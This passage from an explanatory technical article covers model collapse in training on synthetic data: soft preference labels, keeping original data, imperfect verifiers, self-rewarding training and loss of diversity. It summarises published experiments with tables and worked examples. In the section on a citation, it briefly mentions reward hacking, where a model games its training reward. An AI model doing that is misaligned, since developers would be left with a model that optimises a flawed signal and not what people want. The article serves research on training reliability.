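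If 60% of people prefer coffee, training on a soft label of 0.6 produces a reward gap of 0.41, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. With a hard majority label, the gap can grow without limit, so for the table we assume that training stops at a gap of 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% probability of preferring coffee. We also assume that the starting model suggests each drink equally often.

| Training | Coffee's share, soft label of 0.6 | Coffee's share, hard majority label |
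|---|---|---|
| One round, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 99% |
| Five rounds, $\beta = 1$, each starting from the last model | 88% | over 99.99% |
| One round, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% | over 99.99% |

The soft label keeps the split only in the first row. In the second, every round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, even though the judge correctly reports 60% each time. Ten such rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Measuring the penalty against the original model in every round would stop the odds from compounding. The result also depends on the starting model. If it already suggests coffee 90% of the time, one round with the soft label and $\beta = 1$ raises that to 93%, further from what people want.

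Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers. In theory, the trained model then matches the reward model's preferences whatever its starting point. They measured the mismatch as a divergence, with zero meaning a perfect match. With $\beta = 1$, their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B.

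These results are less informative about opinions than the theory is. The measure compares the probabilities of two complete responses, and longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so a difference in length can look like a strong preference. A closer match also didn't increase variety. On Llama-2, entropy, the reported measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

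### The citation behind the collapse claim

In the introduction to their paper on probes, Radharapu and colleagues write that down-weighting uncertain judgments keeps noisy labels from causing reward hacking and model collapse. They cite Gao and colleagues for reward hacking and "Zhang et al., 2024" for model collapse. The only 2024 paper in their reference list with a first author named Zhang is *Diverging Preferences*, the study of why annotators disagree.

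That paper supports a concern about preference collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models and LLM judges pick clear winners even when people disagree, and they warn that a language model trained on such rewards may learn to serve only one point of view. But they didn't test this by training a language model on those rewards. In their main experiments, they trained reward models and tested judges, but didn't repeat the training over successive generations or measure how varied a model's outputs were.

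The paper also traces most disagreement to taste, which fits poorly with the idea of "noisy labels". Down-weighting a divided question wouldn't restore the minority's share either, because the ratio of votes stays the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive examples or handling them specially during training. That might stop a model from learning one side's view, but they don't test its effect on a trained model.

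### Keeping the original data

The best-tested protection against degradation over generations is to keep the earlier data when adding model-written data, which doesn't require a judge. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each generation, the new model wrote a dataset as large as the original, and the researchers either replaced the previous data with it or added it to everything collected so far. Replacing the data increased the error on held-out stories for every model and sampling temperature, while adding to it left the error the same or lower.

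The second version also gave later models more data, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers replaced the data but let the synthetic dataset grow at the same rate. Models still got worse, but more slowly. A simple linear model shows why. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Generation | Data replaced | Synthetic data only, growing each time | New data added to old |
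|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the dataset, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as it would if each dataset replaced the last. The total therefore stays below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the error one generation adds under replacement. Under replacement, every generation adds its noise in full.

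Keeping the original data does less to preserve variety. In an experiment on images of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. The "real" data in the language experiment, TinyStories, were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the fixed set of good data that protected the later models did not have to be written by people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks of models that learn from one another, similarly concludes that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable.

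Developers can also change how models learn from synthetic text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested truncated cross-entropy, a modified loss, on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 over several generations. Each generation trained on one new batch of authentic text and older batches that earlier models had rewritten. The paper reports that the loss reduced collapse on tests of mathematics, logic and factual recall without harming training overall.

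### Selecting with an imperfect verifier

For data with right answers, a judge can help by removing wrong items before the next model sees them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive how good it has to be. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the share of right labels that the verifier keeps and $\psi$ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. With two possible labels and unlimited data, the next model learns the best possible rule if

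$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and the exact opposite rule if $p$ is above $p_*$. The condition amounts to saying that most of the kept labels must be right, since $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$ is the same inequality.

The verifier therefore doesn't have to be very accurate. One LLM verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey kept 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a $p_*$ of 0.71. But if 80% of a generator's answers to hard problems are wrong, only 38% of the answers this verifier keeps are right. A stricter confidence threshold that kept 50% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would raise $p_*$ to 0.91. Then 71% of the kept answers would be right, though the batch would be about a third as large.

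As with filtered preference labels, the gain from a stricter threshold depends on how well confidence ranks the answers. If confidence is calibrated, the developer can also estimate how many of the kept answers are right. Here the developer would see that fewer than half of the first batch are right, provided the calibration still holds for the new generator's answers.

Feng and colleagues tested verification on a small transformer trained on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its single best guess was within 1% of the correct answer 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time, so the model often generated a correct answer without giving it the highest probability.

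Feng and colleagues then trained new models on up to 10 million of the transformer's own answers. Without verification, the new models did worse than the original, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried noisy verifiers that kept every right answer and some of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model began to beat the original at a $p_*$ of about 0.65. At that value, the verifier keeps 54% of wrong answers, and only about a third of the answers it keeps are right. Feng and colleagues call this value close to the generator's error rate, but that rate was about 80% in the earlier test. The theory may be too strict for this task because it allows only two labels, so each example has only one possible wrong label, whereas wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another.

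Training on more data selected by an imperfect verifier doesn't always produce a better model. In simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. With more data, random errors average out, but the new model may also learn the verifier's consistent mistakes more precisely.

In a test on news summaries, the more capable model was not the better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles and had it summarise all of them. They then selected summaries for training by their word overlap with human-written ones, by the probability Llama-2 gave them, or by the probability a fine-tuned Llama-3 gave them. Word overlap worked best, and a model trained on an eighth of the summaries, selected this way, beat one trained on the whole set of human summaries. The model trained on Llama-2's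 selection also beat the original generator, while Llama-3's selection did about as well as a random one, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries.

Feng and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the new model does worse than its generator. Their experiments cover one round of retraining, so they show that selection can improve synthetic data, but not what happens to variety after several rounds. The selection rules used known answers or token probabilities, and the study didn't measure how well calibrated a judge's confidence was.

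### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding training, one model writes answers, ranks them and trains on the ranking, so an error in its judgment can affect both the next model and the next judge. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use disagreement between successive versions of the model as a sign of doubt. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
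2. It scores each answer by how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training, and ranks the five.
3. The previous version of the model ranks the same answers in the same way.
4. The researchers measure how well the two rankings agree with Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1, and convert its average over all prompts into a consistency rate, $C = (\tau+1)/2$.
5. The model trains with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt, with $C$ as the soft label for the best.

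The experiment began with about 3,400 human-written examples and 21,000 prompts, and included two rounds of self-rewarding. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Llama-3: round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-2: round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | – | 49.4% | – |
| Hard labels | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
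| One fixed soft label | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External reward model | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

With hard labels, Llama-2 lost nine points in two rounds. CREAM prevented this, but so did a fixed soft label chosen by trial, which recovered about 95% of the difference between hard labels and CREAM. Most of the benefit on Llama-2 therefore came from making every label less extreme. CREAM gives all the pairs in a round the same label, so it can't soften the labels of doubtful pairs more than those of obvious ones. On Llama-3, CREAM gained two more points than the fixed label, perhaps because its label changes between rounds.

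The consistency rate is a poor estimate of accuracy. By the second round, Llama-3's rankings under CREAM had a consistency of 0.92 with those of the previous version, but its accuracy in picking the better of two answers was at most 70%. A model that changes little between rounds will produce similar rankings whether or not they are right. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the earlier version with an external reward model as the source of the comparison ranking in the first round. This raised Llama-2's average accuracy by 1.3 points but made almost no difference to Llama-3's.

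For Llama-2, a better judge improved accuracy much more than softer labels did. The external reward model, which also used the correct answers to training questions from the test tasks, raised accuracy by ten points over two rounds, compared with about one point for CREAM. Wang and colleagues report that CREAM also helped prevent degradation in later rounds, up to the fifth.

Wrong self-judgments and narrowing data are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* treats unreliable self-evaluation as the main limit on self-improvement and model collapse as an independent limit. The CREAM results concern wrong self-judgments, since the tests measure accuracy and not variety.

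### When good selection narrows the data

A judge that selects exactly what people like can still narrow the data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own selected outputs, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When selection followed people's preferences, the generator produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred class. Mixing in real pictures brought the outputs closer to the original distribution, although a small amount wasn't enough when an adversary had manipulated the selection.

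*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to cases where people's tastes change along with the model's outputs. It identifies loss of diversity as a risk and uses real data to steer the process, with tests on images and short news texts. More accurate selection doesn't prevent the loss of diversity in these loops, because the selection itself causes it.

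A confidence filter can also reduce the share of hard problems in the training data, even if the judge stays perfectly calibrated and every answer kept is correct. Suppose the filter rejects every wrong answer and keeps 95% of right answers to easy problems, but only 50% of right answers to hard ones because the judge is less confident about them. If hard problems account for 20% of the right answers at the start, their share falls to 12% after one round. If each new model then generates problems and right answers in the same proportions as its training data, the share falls to 1% after five rounds.

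The experiments show signs of this. Feng and colleagues suggest that selecting its own summaries worked well for Llama-2 because it favoured examples that are easy to learn, which helps a model trained on little data but could reduce variety if repeated. They also attribute the gain partly to news articles that the original generator had never seen. In Lin and colleagues' self-training experiment, the judge trained on imperfect majority-vote labels did better partly because more of its pairs passed the filter.

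Developers can limit the narrowing by drawing prompts from a fixed set in every round and keeping a set number of answers for each kind of problem. The judge then ranks answers to similar problems against one another, so its lower confidence on hard problems no longer determines how many of those answers remain. For preference data, keeping the original prompts and soft labels helps preserve the record of how people disagree, but the training objective must also preserve that disagreement, as the coffee example shows.

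Judges also usually score one answer or one pair at a time. A judge could give each of a thousand nearly identical correct answers a confidence of 0.99 and be right every time. Detecting the lack of variety requires measuring the whole batch, such as by counting how many different solution methods it contains or how often each side of a disputed question appears.
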